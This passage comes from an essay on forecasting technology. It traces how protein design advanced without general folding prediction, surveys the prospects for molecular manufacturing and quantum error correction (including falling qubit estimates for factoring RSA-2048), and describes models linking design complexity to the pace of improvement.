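The engineer Eric Drexler answered this argument before most of the work on design had begun. In *Molecular engineering*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), he conceded that chemists could not predict the shape of a natural protein, "an ability that might seem requisite to the design of new proteins" (Drexler, 1981). He gave two main reasons why design could go ahead anyway.

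One of Drexler's arguments was that natural proteins are unusually hard cases for predicting folding. Natural selection keeps a protein that folds reliably and lasts long enough in the cell, whether or not a chemist could predict its shape. Random mutations seldom make a protein more stable, so destabilizing ones build up until it is only just stable enough. If the true shape has only slightly lower energy than the alternatives, a small error in the calculation can lead to the wrong prediction. Drexler concluded that natural proteins "are not designed to fold predictably".

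The other reason was that designers could choose which sequence to make. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

This calculation shows that usable sequences exist, but not that anyone can find them. A random search would never hit one in 10⁷⁰⁰, so the argument rests on Drexler's further claim that designers knew enough chemistry to choose sequences deliberately. He argued that they could place electric charges, water-repelling groups and chemical cross-links where these would hold the intended shape together, and that even a low success rate would gradually build up a stock of working designs. In 1981 he had little evidence for this. His best example was a chain of 34 amino acids that chemists had designed to interact with RNA, and it did.

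Drexler also suggested that if proteins proved intractable, engineers could develop some other chain molecule that coiled predictably. In the timing model, this is a second route that would avoid protein folding altogether.

In 1983 the biochemist Carl Pabo, writing in Nature, suggested turning the folding problem round. A designer could start with a fixed backbone, the path that the chain takes through space, and look for sequences that would fit it. This became known as the *inverse folding problem*. If f(s) is the shape that sequence s takes, the two problems are:

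*folding: given a sequence s, find f(s)*

*inverse folding: given a shape t, find any s for which f(s) = t*

Predicting how a protein folds has one right answer for each protein. Designing a protein to fold into a target shape may have an enormous number of right answers, and the designer can discard every sequence whose shape is in doubt. But the designer still needs good reason to think that the chosen sequence will fold into the target shape. Deliberate design therefore required some ability to predict folding, but not general prediction, which has to work for whatever sequences evolution has produced.

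### From helix bundles to Top7

In the late 1980s William DeGrado and colleagues designed proteins from four helices (coiled stretches of chain) packed side by side. *The ascent of man(made oxidoreductases)* explains that they repeated a pattern of seven amino acids along each helix. Such a pattern can put the water-repelling amino acids on one side of each helix, so that the helices pack together with those sides facing inward, away from the water. In a 1988 note on his earlier predictions, Drexler pointed out that unfolding one of these proteins took 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. Designers could evidently make proteins more stable than natural selection requires.

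But the bundles were only a partial success. Ai and colleagues describe designs of this period as molten globules, which have roughly the right shape but a loose interior that does not settle into one arrangement. Whether DeGrado reached the milestone depends on how definite the shape has to be.

In 1997 Bassil Dahiyat and Stephen Mayo had a computer choose every amino acid in a protein. They started with the backbone of a zinc finger, a small natural structure, and their version had 28 amino acids. With twenty possible amino acids at each position, there were about 3 × 10³⁶ possible sequences. According to *Design and Engineering of Miniproteins*, they reduced this to about 2 × 10²⁷ by allowing only certain amino acids, mostly water-repelling ones, in the core and a different set on the surface. Their program then searched these sequences for the one with the best calculated energy. The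 measured structure of the resulting protein closely matched the target.

Dahiyat and Mayo had used a shape found in nature, so it was already known to be possible. In *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy* (2003), Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues set out to make one that nobody had seen in nature. They sketched an arrangement of helices and strands for a chain of 93 amino acids, and built 172 rough backbones to fit the sketch. Their program then found the best sequence for each backbone, but the calculated energies were worse than those of natural proteins, because the backbones had been drawn without regard to packing and no sequence packed well into them.

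They solved this by alternately choosing the best sequence for the current backbone and adjusting the backbone to suit the current sequence. After many cycles the backbone had moved only 1.1 ångströms on average (a carbon–carbon bond is about 1.5), but 69 per cent of the amino acids had changed. The team made the resulting protein, Top7, and measured its structure with X-rays. The backbone differed from the design by an average of 1.17 ångströms, and the protein stayed folded at 98 °C.

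At that time the best predictions for natural proteins of similar length were off by more than 4 ångströms. Kuhlman and colleagues offered explanations much like Drexler's. They could change the sequence whenever the search got stuck, and they could make the protein so stable that errors in the calculated energies mattered less. Top7 also had no function to perform. Natural proteins often need awkward regions to function, and those regions are especially hard to predict.

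But research on prediction did help. The step that adjusted the backbone was in effect a structure prediction, and the team used Rosetta, a program they had developed to predict structures. Rosetta was too inaccurate for most natural proteins but good enough for the ones the team chose to make. Without decades of work on the still-unsolved prediction problem, Top7 would probably have come later.

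General prediction arrived in 2020. In that year's round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. It is a neural network trained on the public archive of measured structures and the sequences of related proteins. In 1981 Drexler had described predicting a protein's shape by searching for the one with the lowest energy or by following the chain as it folds. AlphaFold 2 did neither, so even the precondition could be met in a way he had not listed.

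Top7 came 17 years before AlphaFold 2, and DeGrado's bundles came more than 30 years before it. A forecaster in 1981 who thought protein design required a general way to predict folding, and who guessed exactly when that would arrive, would still have put the design of the first new protein shape at least 17 years too late.

### What general prediction added

Most customers for designed proteins want a protein that does something, and the simplest function is sticking to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. A protein that does this is called a binder. The designer can make the binder as simple and stable as they like, but has less freedom than the makers of Top7 had, because the target is usually a natural protein that the designer cannot change.

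Prediction is useful for checking designs before anyone makes them. In a common procedure that Ai and colleagues describe, a program called RFdiffusion generates backbones that fit against the target, a second program chooses sequences for them, and AlphaFold 2 predicts whether the chain will fold and bind as intended. Another program, BindCraft, uses AlphaFold 2 to calculate which changes to the sequence would improve the predicted fit.

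Laboratories now have to make far fewer proteins to find one that binds a target. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, writes that early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods screen tens or hundreds. In that study, Anthropic's AI models spent one or two days on each run, choosing binding sites on each target, using public design programs and ranking the results with structure predictors. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. About 27 per cent bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

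In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's own models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders, and specialised programs supplied the sequences and picked the candidates. Of 322 designs, 35 (11 per cent) bound their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this rate with the 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper.

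| Designed binders | Tested | Bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of earlier designs, 13 targets | 3,532 | 391 | 11% |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | | | 19% |
| Open competition, one target (RBX1) | 245 | 9 | 4% |
| Anthropic's models, same target | 90 | 28 | 31% |
| Anthropic's models, all 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 5 targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |

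Some targets are much easier than others, so these rates are not a ranking. More than half of OpenAI's successes were against a single target, and only one was against the hardest. The two rows for RBX1 are the fairest comparison because everyone was targeting the same protein.

Better prediction does not explain all of the improvement. Programs for generating backbones and choosing sequences improved at about the same time, and the makers of one, RFdiffusion, built it by retraining a network for structure prediction. The clearest evidence for the value of prediction comes from Anthropic's study, in which models ranked designs mainly by the predictors' confidence. Of the designs that the models ranked first, 49 per cent bound, compared with 27 per cent of all designs. However, Ai and colleagues write that these confidence scores do not correlate with how tightly a protein binds.

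OpenAI's results also fit Drexler's distinction. The Japanese news site oaoage reports in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) that the models remain weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. But in one computer-based test of design, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. The design work still relied partly on prediction, because specialised structure predictors screened the candidates for laboratory testing.

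Enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are harder to design than binders. An enzyme has to hold a few chemical groups in exactly the right places during the reaction, and often has to move as well. Computational designs still fall short of natural enzymes in speed and efficiency, according to the status report's chapter on enzymes, although another chapter cites a few that come close for one reaction. AlphaFold 2 did not remove this difficulty, because it predicts a resting shape and gives little information about movement.

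Designers could make a protein with a stable new shape without predicting folding, but prediction became valuable when they wanted proteins that worked with natural ones. Engineers can often avoid explaining a natural system by building something simpler, but they lose part of that advantage if what they build has to interact with the natural system.

### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's 1981 paper was mainly about a much larger milestone, building devices with every atom in a specified place. Protein design was the first step. Designed proteins would serve as parts for molecular machines, which would build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials. The second generation could work without water and at extreme temperatures. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that by 1985 he was lecturing about "replicating assemblers". An assembler would resemble a tiny industrial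 robot, holding reactive molecules in position so that they joined exactly where its builders wanted. The funder Open Philanthropy lists very powerful computers and the fast assembly of large objects from raw materials among the proposed capabilities.

Drexler argued that anyone who denied this was feasible would have to defend at least one of three claims: that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build second-generation machines. He thought all three were hard to defend. He also answered the objection that organisms would already use such machines if they were possible. The same reasoning would imply that nerves carry signals faster than wires and that the wheel is useless, and it overlooks the fact that evolution can reach only what small steps lead to.

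He was right about the first of the three. But his argument was about feasibility and included no dates, and he warned twice that it would be foolish to play down the time and effort involved. In 1988 he called successful protein engineering a milestone in the same research programme. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, finds "little success in producing working nanomachines of the types originally envisaged".

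Even the intermediate step, machines made of protein, is at an early stage. Drexler's paper had a table that matched struts, motors, bearings and pumps to molecules that already did those jobs in cells. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (2026) lists some parts that designers have since made, including switches, hinges, an axle with a rotor, and a walker that moves in no particular direction. The 2026 paper describes a protein that steps along a strand of DNA, and identifies the main difficulty as getting flexible parts to bind, move and use energy in a coordinated way. A factory would need many such machines working together, and then a way to get from proteins to harder materials.

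The long wait could be due to technical difficulty or to neglect. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time, because its own atoms would be too bulky and would stick to the ones it was moving. Drexler replied that assemblers would not need to pick up single atoms, because they would guide reactive molecules, as enzymes do. If Smalley was right about the whole class of machines, the milestone is impossible. But too few people may have tried to reach it. Protein engineering made money early, and companies were selling engineered enzymes in washing powder by the late 1980s. Advanced molecular machines offer no comparable product along the way, and Drexler wrote that interest falls as the expected wait grows. The record does not show how much of the delay comes from difficulty and how much from neglect, but in either case success in protein design was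 poor evidence that molecular manufacturing was close.

### Whether precise fabrication can replace design knowledge

In the exchange about fusion under Kokotajlo's essay, Veedrac gave useful, self-replicating nanoscale robots as a different example of a problem that brute force might not solve. Veedrac doubted that being able to put every atom in a cubic millimetre of matter exactly where you wanted it would close much of the gap, because nobody would know where to put the atoms. A cubic millimetre of diamond contains more than 10²⁰ of them.

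Kokotajlo said he knew too little about nanotechnology to judge the example, but he suspected it did not count against the optimist in his essay. He defended the claim that brute force can replace insight only for AI, and was unsure whether it holds in general. Veedrac granted that precise fabrication would let researchers try ideas quickly, but thought this would help their research more than replace it.

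The history of protein design gives Veedrac some support. By 1981 biologists could write a gene for a new protein and have bacteria build the protein with nearly every amino acid in its specified place. This was precise enough to make Top7, but designers needed another 22 years to work out its amino acid sequence.

Yet protein engineers can also make and test proteins instead of understanding them. In *directed evolution*, they make many random variants of a protein, keep the ones that work best, and repeat. Ai and colleagues report that enzymes improved this way generally outperform computer-designed ones. The method works because engineers start with a protein that already does the job a little, can test variants cheaply, and can detect small improvements.

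A self-replicating robot may not offer such a starting point. A machine that lacks just one of the functions it needs to copy itself makes no copies, so a replication test cannot distinguish it from a useless machine. The robot's builders could test and improve each part separately, but they would first have to know which parts it needs and how they should fit together, and precise fabrication would not give them that knowledge.

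## Quantum computers and error correction

Protein designers got round the folding problem, but nobody has found a way round error correction for quantum computers, and there are strong theoretical reasons to think long computations require it. The argument that a hard precondition will delay a technology is therefore closer to being valid for quantum computing than for aeroplanes, fusion or proteins.

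A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which may be single atoms or small superconducting circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Describing 1,000 qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ numbers, one for every possible string of 0s and 1s. A quantum algorithm makes these possibilities interfere so wrong answers mostly cancel out.

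In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers. It would break RSA, a widely used cipher that is secure only while nobody can split a public number into its two secret prime factors. The field's standard milestone is factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number (617 decimal digits) on a quantum computer.

### Why long computations fail

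Stray interactions with the surroundings disturb a superposition, which physicists call decoherence, and imperfect control adds further errors. If each operation goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error spoils the result, then:

*chance that N operations all succeed = (1 − p)ᴺ*

Suppose a machine makes one error per thousand operations, which is good by current standards. A run of a thousand operations then finishes without error about 37 per cent of the time, a run of ten thousand about once in 22,000 attempts, and a run of a million less than once in 10⁴³⁴ attempts. An operator can check an answer by multiplying the factors, and so could repeat a failed run many times, but could not make 10⁴³⁴ attempts.

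*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) describes a computation that uses about 700 million of the most resource-intensive operations in each run. Without error correction, a run would need an error rate of about one in 700 million operations to have even a 37 per cent chance of success.

A clever arrangement of uncorrected operations cannot solve the problem either. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* proves that a noisy quantum circuit must grow exponentially with the number of steps if it receives no fresh qubits along the way. Any practical design for a long computation therefore has to keep removing errors, though designers can choose among many codes for doing this.

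Error correction is necessary only if the factoring is done on a quantum computer. Ordinary computers can also factor RSA numbers, and in September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit one. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers 2,048 bits out of reach for ordinary computers. The monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number is roughly 35 billion times harder than factoring an 896-bit one by the best known method. But nobody has proved that a much faster method for ordinary computers is impossible.

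### The objection of 1996

*Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* (Haroche and Raimond, 1996) is the classic case against large quantum computers. It defines R as the time a qubit keeps its superposition divided by the time one operation takes. For a computation to have a good chance of success, R has to be about as large as the number of qubits times the number of operations.

Factoring a four-bit number would take about 20 qubits and 20,000 operations, so a qubit would have to survive about 400,000 times as long as one operation takes. This ratio grows with at least the cube of the number's length, which gives 4 × 10¹¹ for a 400-bit number. If each operation took a tenth of a millisecond, a qubit would then have to survive for more than a year.

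Faster operations would not help much, because the lasers that speed them up also disturb the qubits. Haroche and Raimond calculated that R could not much exceed three million for any device of this kind. Without error correction, an optical quantum computer could therefore factor numbers of at most four bits.

They knew that theorists had begun to propose error-correcting codes, but expected the codes to become "exceedingly difficult" to use beyond a few operations, because detecting and repairing errors would introduce new ones. They concluded that large calculations would remain "an impossible dream for the foreseeable future".

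### Shor's code and the threshold theorem

Ordinary computers protect a bit by copying it, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. In 1995 Shor showed how to avoid both problems by spreading the information in one qubit over nine. The nine physical qubits make up one *logical qubit*, and the code can repair any error that affects only one of them.

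In *Reliable Quantum Computers*, a talk from December 1996, Preskill explains how a quantum computer can correct its errors. The information is in the correlations among the qubits, so a measurement that compares them can reveal which one went wrong without revealing what they store. The measurement also forces a slight error to become either no error or a complete flip, which the operator can undo. Small errors therefore do not accumulate the way they do in analogue machines.

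This left Haroche and Raimond's point that the repairs are themselves faulty. Preskill worked through a simplified case, using a code that stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones. The code fails only if two errors occur close together, so its error rate depends on the square of the physical rate ε:

*error rate after encoding ≈ 684 × ε²*

Encoding reduces errors only if 684 × ε² is less than ε, so ε must be below 1/684, or about 0.15 per cent. Below this threshold, the designer can replace each of the seven qubits with another block of seven, and so on.

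| Levels of encoding | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Starting from 1 error in 10,000 | Starting from 1 error in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.002 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 |
| 2 | 49 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 |
| 3 | 343 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.018 |

Three levels of error correction make errors more than a hundred million times rarer if the qubits are good enough, but each level makes errors more common if the qubits are slightly worse than the threshold. Substitution, here using more qubits to make up for their poor quality, works only when the qubits' error rate is below the threshold.

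According to the *threshold theorem*, a quantum computation can be any length if the physical error rate is below a fixed value. The number of physical qubits per logical qubit grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. Several groups proved versions of the theorem in 1996 and 1997. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, put the threshold near one error in a million operations, and Preskill's fuller analysis gave about one in 10,000. For the surface code, which later became the standard design, the threshold is close to one in a hundred.

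The theorem contradicted the central claim of the 1996 objection, that R must grow with the length of the computation. Monroe and Wineland (1996) replied in *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable* that, according to Shor, a fixed R between 10⁴ and 10⁸ might be enough for any number of operations. Haroche and Raimond's own physical limit of three million falls within that range. Preskill argued similarly in *Quantum Computing: Pro and Con* that one error in a million might already be good enough.

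Haroche and Raimond were not persuaded. They replied that codes would impose a "tremendous overload" on experiments that were already very hard, and that time would tell, perhaps within a decade. In 2010 the blog post *The future of quantum computing back then* said they had been essentially correct. They were right that large machines were a long way off, and Preskill's estimate that factoring a 430-bit number would take about a million qubits supported this. But the theorem greatly weakened their reason for thinking such machines practically impossible.

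### Doubts about the theorem's assumptions

Preskill's calculation assumes that errors occur at random and independently. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov complained in *Revisiting the hopes for scalable quantum computation* (2012) that leading researchers cited the theorem without stating its restrictions. He has also argued that no real device can satisfy the assumptions exactly, and that nobody has shown how closely a device must satisfy them. The mathematician Gil Kalai conjectures that noise in devices with many qubits will make error correction fail, either because errors affect many qubits together or because engineers cannot make them rare enough.

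Theorists have replied by proving the theorem for some kinds of correlated noise, as long as the correlations are weak enough. They also reject the objection, made by Dyakonov and by Haroche and Raimond, that nobody could control the 10³⁰⁰ numbers describing 1,000 qubits. Error correction needs only a few repeated comparisons among neighbouring qubits, and the operator never handles those numbers individually.

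Proofs that assume a certain kind of noise cannot establish what noise a real machine has, so an experiment was needed to address the dispute. In 2024 Google researchers stored a logical qubit in the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid and compares only neighbours. The size of a patch of this code is its *distance*, roughly the number of errors that must occur together in the right pattern to corrupt the logical qubit undetected. The researchers tested distances of 3, 5 and 7, and each increase cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest patch used 101 qubits and made an error in about 0.14 per cent of its correction cycles. It kept its information more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

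This is what the theorem predicts below the threshold, and it counts against the strongest versions of the sceptics' claim. But in a related test with a simpler code, the researchers found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour. Each of Gidney's factoring runs would last twelve hours, so engineers would have to make such bursts much rarer. The sceptics were right to ask about correlated noise, but these bursts look more like an engineering fault than a physical limit.

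### Calculating the distance to the milestone

Forecasters can compare existing machines with the numerical requirements for factoring, as they can with fusion's triple product. Gidney's calculation for a 2,048-bit number derives the hardware requirements from the algorithm. It assumes a square grid of qubits, one error per thousand operations, and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond.

The computation occupies fewer than 1,600 logical qubits for about twelve hours. At a million cycles per second, that gives about 6.9 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error. If the error rate is one in 10¹⁵, a run has a 93 per cent chance of avoiding all of them. Gidney estimates that a surface-code patch of distance 25 reaches this rate, using 2 × (25 + 1)² = 1,352 physical qubits. Idle logical qubits can share protection in a denser arrangement that needs only 430 each. The total is:

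| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Space for computing | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

The algorithm needs about nine runs, which take five days including failures. Gidney rounds these figures up to a million qubits and a week.

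The logical part of such estimates is now very secure. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote a computer-checked account of the algorithm and the logical resources an earlier design requires. The physical part depends on how hardware behaves. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney assumes a grid with no defective qubits, which no manufacturer can guarantee.

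Google's 2024 result shows how much qubit quality matters. If each increase of two in distance kept cutting errors by a factor of 2.14, a patch would need a distance of about 81 to reach Gidney's target. His formula puts that at about 13,400 physical qubits per logical qubit, ten times as many as he assumes. Halving the physical error rate would roughly double the factor to 4.3 and bring the patch down to about 3,900 qubits. A forecast based only on the number of qubits per chip would miss this improvement.

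### Why the target moved

Gidney's 2025 estimate of under a million qubits was the latest in a long series of falling estimates. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists earlier ones, going back to 6.5 billion qubits in 2009, and gives its own estimate of 20 million. Gidney's 2025 estimate used the same physical assumptions as the 2019 paper, and Gidney saw no way to reduce it another tenfold without changing those assumptions.

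Within nine months, other researchers changed some of Gidney's assumptions. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, kept his error rate and speed but allowed connections between qubits that are not neighbours. This permits codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, and they estimate that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits would be enough. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, propose moving atoms with lasers so that any two can interact. Their smallest designs for RSA-2048 use 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, and a faster one uses about 102,000.

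*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) estimates that running the algorithm would take 22,593 qubits on a superconducting design whose hardware suppresses one of the two basic types of error. This figure assumes that the suppressed type never occurs. If each qubit suffers it about once an hour, the estimate doubles to about 45,000.

| Published | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
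|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6.5 billion | 410 days | Grid, slow and noisier |
| 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | Grid |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Grid |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections |
| March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| March 2026 | 11,000 to 14,000 | Decades | Movable atoms |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.1 days | One type of error absent |
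| November 2026 | 997,000 | 2.7 days | Grid |

The last row comes from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), which uses Gidney's hardware model. Sharma and Lau reduced the running time, but their design still needs just under a million qubits, so Gidney's remark about the limits of those assumptions has held up so far. They also calculate that the smallest atomic designs would take about 25 to 110 years to factor one number.

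Much of the fall in qubit numbers since 2019 came from accepting longer runs. Gidney's design uses one-twentieth as many qubits as the 2019 design, but the number of qubits multiplied by the days they run is only about a quarter lower, at about 4.5 million compared with 5.9 million. Between the 2012 and 2019 estimates, the same product fell nearly 200-fold, mostly through better algorithms and codes.

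Low qubit counts are also older than the table suggests. *Factoring 2048-bit RSA Integers in 177 Days with 13436 Qubits* (2021) reached its figure by assuming a separate quantum memory that nobody had built. Not every new design uses fewer qubits. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, spread the work over six linked processors, which may be easier to build than one large one. A forecaster who quotes only the lowest count is also assuming the most demanding hardware.

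The machines are still far behind. Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred qubits. Atomic machines had run error-corrected operations on up to 500 qubits, at about half the threshold error rate. Experimenters had also trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but had not computed with them. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware, and such demonstrations used simplified circuits that relied on knowing the answer.

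In 2019 Google's best-known chip had 53 working qubits, and the target of 20 million was about 380,000 times larger. By 2025 Google had a chip with 105 qubits and the target had fallen to a million, about 9,500 times larger. The ratio had shrunk 40-fold, a factor of two from the larger chip and a factor of 20 from the lower target. Improvements in qubit quality, which this comparison doesn't include, may have mattered more than the extra qubits.

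A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast the number of usable qubits is growing and how fast the number required is falling. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and the number of usable qubits doubles every two years. Closing the gap would take about 27 years if the requirement stayed fixed, but about 13 if it also halved every two years. Between 2012 and 2025, the published requirement halved about every 16 months on average. It cannot keep falling at that rate for much longer, because Sharma and Lau's narrowest circuit still needs 1,271 logical qubits, each of which takes at least one physical qubit.

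The sceptical forecast was sound in form because error correction is necessary and arrived long after the algorithm. But nobody had shown that 20 million qubits were necessary. The best design of 2019 needed that many, and theorists could lower the number by finding better designs. Researchers now use AI in this work too. Sharma and Lau developed their circuits with AI agents and borrowed techniques from a group that used a language model to search for better circuits.

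Demonstrating error correction on a few logical qubits would not complete the machine either. Builders must still make thousands of good qubits work together for days, supply special states for the operations that need the most resources, and process the error measurements as fast as they arrive. Gidney nevertheless recommends phasing out vulnerable ciphers after 2030. The stated reason is a preference for security that does not depend on slow progress, not a forecast that a large enough machine will exist by then.

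### Simulations that may need less

Many physicists want quantum computers mainly for simulating molecules and materials. In 1996 Haroche and Raimond doubted that small machines would be worth building for this purpose, because ordinary computers can simulate a few particles. Preskill thought an interesting simulation might need fewer resources than factoring.

With full error correction, some simulations are easier than factoring. The Fermi–Hubbard model is a simplified description of electrons in a solid. Webster and colleagues estimate that finding its lowest energy on a 16-by-16 lattice would take 58,000 physical qubits and a few minutes per run. On the same type of hardware, factoring would need somewhat more qubits and take about a month.

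It is harder to say whether useful simulations need full error correction. Researchers can estimate the noiseless result by running a noisy circuit many times, deliberately varying the noise, and extrapolating. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the expected number of errors, so at one error per thousand operations, the method works for a few thousand operations but not for a million.

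In 2023 IBM used this approach on a 127-qubit chip to simulate a magnetic system, with up to 2,880 two-qubit operations, and presented the result as evidence that such machines were already useful. Within weeks, several groups reproduced the results on ordinary computers. In March 2025 D-Wave claimed that its machine, which works on a different principle, had simulated magnetic materials beyond the reach of any supercomputer. Other researchers responded with better methods for simulating part of the problem on ordinary computers. In October 2025 Google reported a measurement on its chip that it estimated would take a leading supercomputer 13,000 times as long.

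These claims are harder to settle than a claim to have factored a number. Anyone can check two factors by multiplying them, but a simulation that no ordinary computer can reproduce is difficult to verify, and the comparison changes whenever someone finds a better method for ordinary computers. The experiments are strong evidence that uncorrected machines can do calculations that ordinary computers would need a great deal of computing to imitate. They have not yet shown that such machines can answer practical questions that ordinary computers cannot.

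Useful simulation may have to wait for full error correction, but the case for this is weaker than it is for factoring. Shor's algorithm needs far more operations than an uncorrected machine can perform, whereas nobody knows how few operations the easiest useful simulation would take.

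## Complexity and the pace of progress across many technologies

Flight, the atomic bomb, fusion power, protein design and quantum computing are famous, which makes them a poor sample of technology in general. People still quote the 1903 New York Times editorial on flying machines because the Wrights refuted it within ten weeks, but nobody quotes newspapers that correctly doubted other machines that year. Historians also write less about technologies that never arrived, since these have no successful inventor and often no agreed date of failure.

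Selective memory can make sceptics seem wrong far more often than they were. Suppose sceptics dismissed 100 proposed inventions, and ten of them arrived within a decade. If later writers remember eight of those ten mistakes but only four of the other ninety judgements, two-thirds of the judgements they remember were wrong, compared with one in ten overall. Famous cases of excessive optimism, such as fusion, distort the record in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

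Studies that collect many cases by a fixed rule reduce this problem. Researchers have measured how fast existing technologies improve, how long mathematical problems stay open and how often forecasts come true. None of the studies described here compares a technology's complexity with how long it took to first appear, so they provide partly indirect evidence about arguments that appeal to complexity.

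### A model of interlocking parts

The cost of a product often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This percentage is the *experience rate*, or learning rate, and a typical value is 20 per cent. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, published in PNAS in 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues built a model to explain why some technologies have higher rates than others.

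In the model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it. The design complexity, d, is the number of components each change affects, including the one being changed. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component and draws new random costs for all d affected components. The inventor keeps the change if it lowers the total cost of these components and discards it otherwise.

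With a single component whose cost can be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that a new draw beats the present cost equals the present cost. Improvements become rarer as the cost falls, and after t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t). Nine attempts bring it to a tenth, and 99 to a hundredth. When components interlock, an attempt succeeds only if several random draws are low together. Halving the cost then makes the next success half as likely if d is 1, but only an eighth as likely if d is 3. In the long run:

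*cost is proportional to (number of attempts)^(−1 ÷ (γ × d))*

Here γ measures how hard the individual components are to improve. If γ is 1, a tenfold cost reduction takes 10ᵈ times as many attempts.

| Design complexity (d) | Attempts needed for a tenfold cost reduction | Cost reduction per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 29% |
| 3 | 1,000 times as many | 21% |
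| 4 | 10,000 times as many | 16% |

These figures are multiples of the attempts already made. If a technology of complexity 3 is on its long-run curve after 50 attempts, it will need about 50,000 attempts to reach a tenth of its present cost.

The wait depends on how quickly attempts accumulate. If inventors make the same number every year, a thousandfold increase in total attempts takes a thousand times as long. But if the total doubles every two years, a tenfold cost reduction takes about 7 years at complexity 1 and about 20 at complexity 3. The more complex technology then takes about three times as long, a much smaller difference than under constant effort.

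In the model, the number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, so the model does not support the claim that a technology will improve more slowly just because it has more parts. When some components are more entangled than others, the slowest to improve eventually determines the overall rate. But a component can improve through a change to itself or to any other component that affects it, so an entangled component is a bottleneck only if no simpler change would improve it. Similarly, a hard precondition delays a milestone only if no quicker route avoids it. A technology with one bottleneck tends to stay the same for long periods and then improve suddenly, so a plateau is weak evidence that progress has ended.

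The inventors in this model try things at random and learn nothing from their failures. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. Engineers can also redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another, but the model keeps the design fixed. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this and earlier models for leaving out the exchange of ideas between science and technology.

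### A test on 27 technologies

McNerney and colleagues proposed a test of their prediction but did not carry it out. Basnet and Magee (2017) made the first such test in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, using 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. To estimate how much the parts of each technology interact, they counted six terms, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in its 100 most-cited patents. Inventors often use these words when a change in one part causes trouble in another.

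Technologies with fewer such words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about once in 500 times. It stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in twenty random selections of half the technologies.

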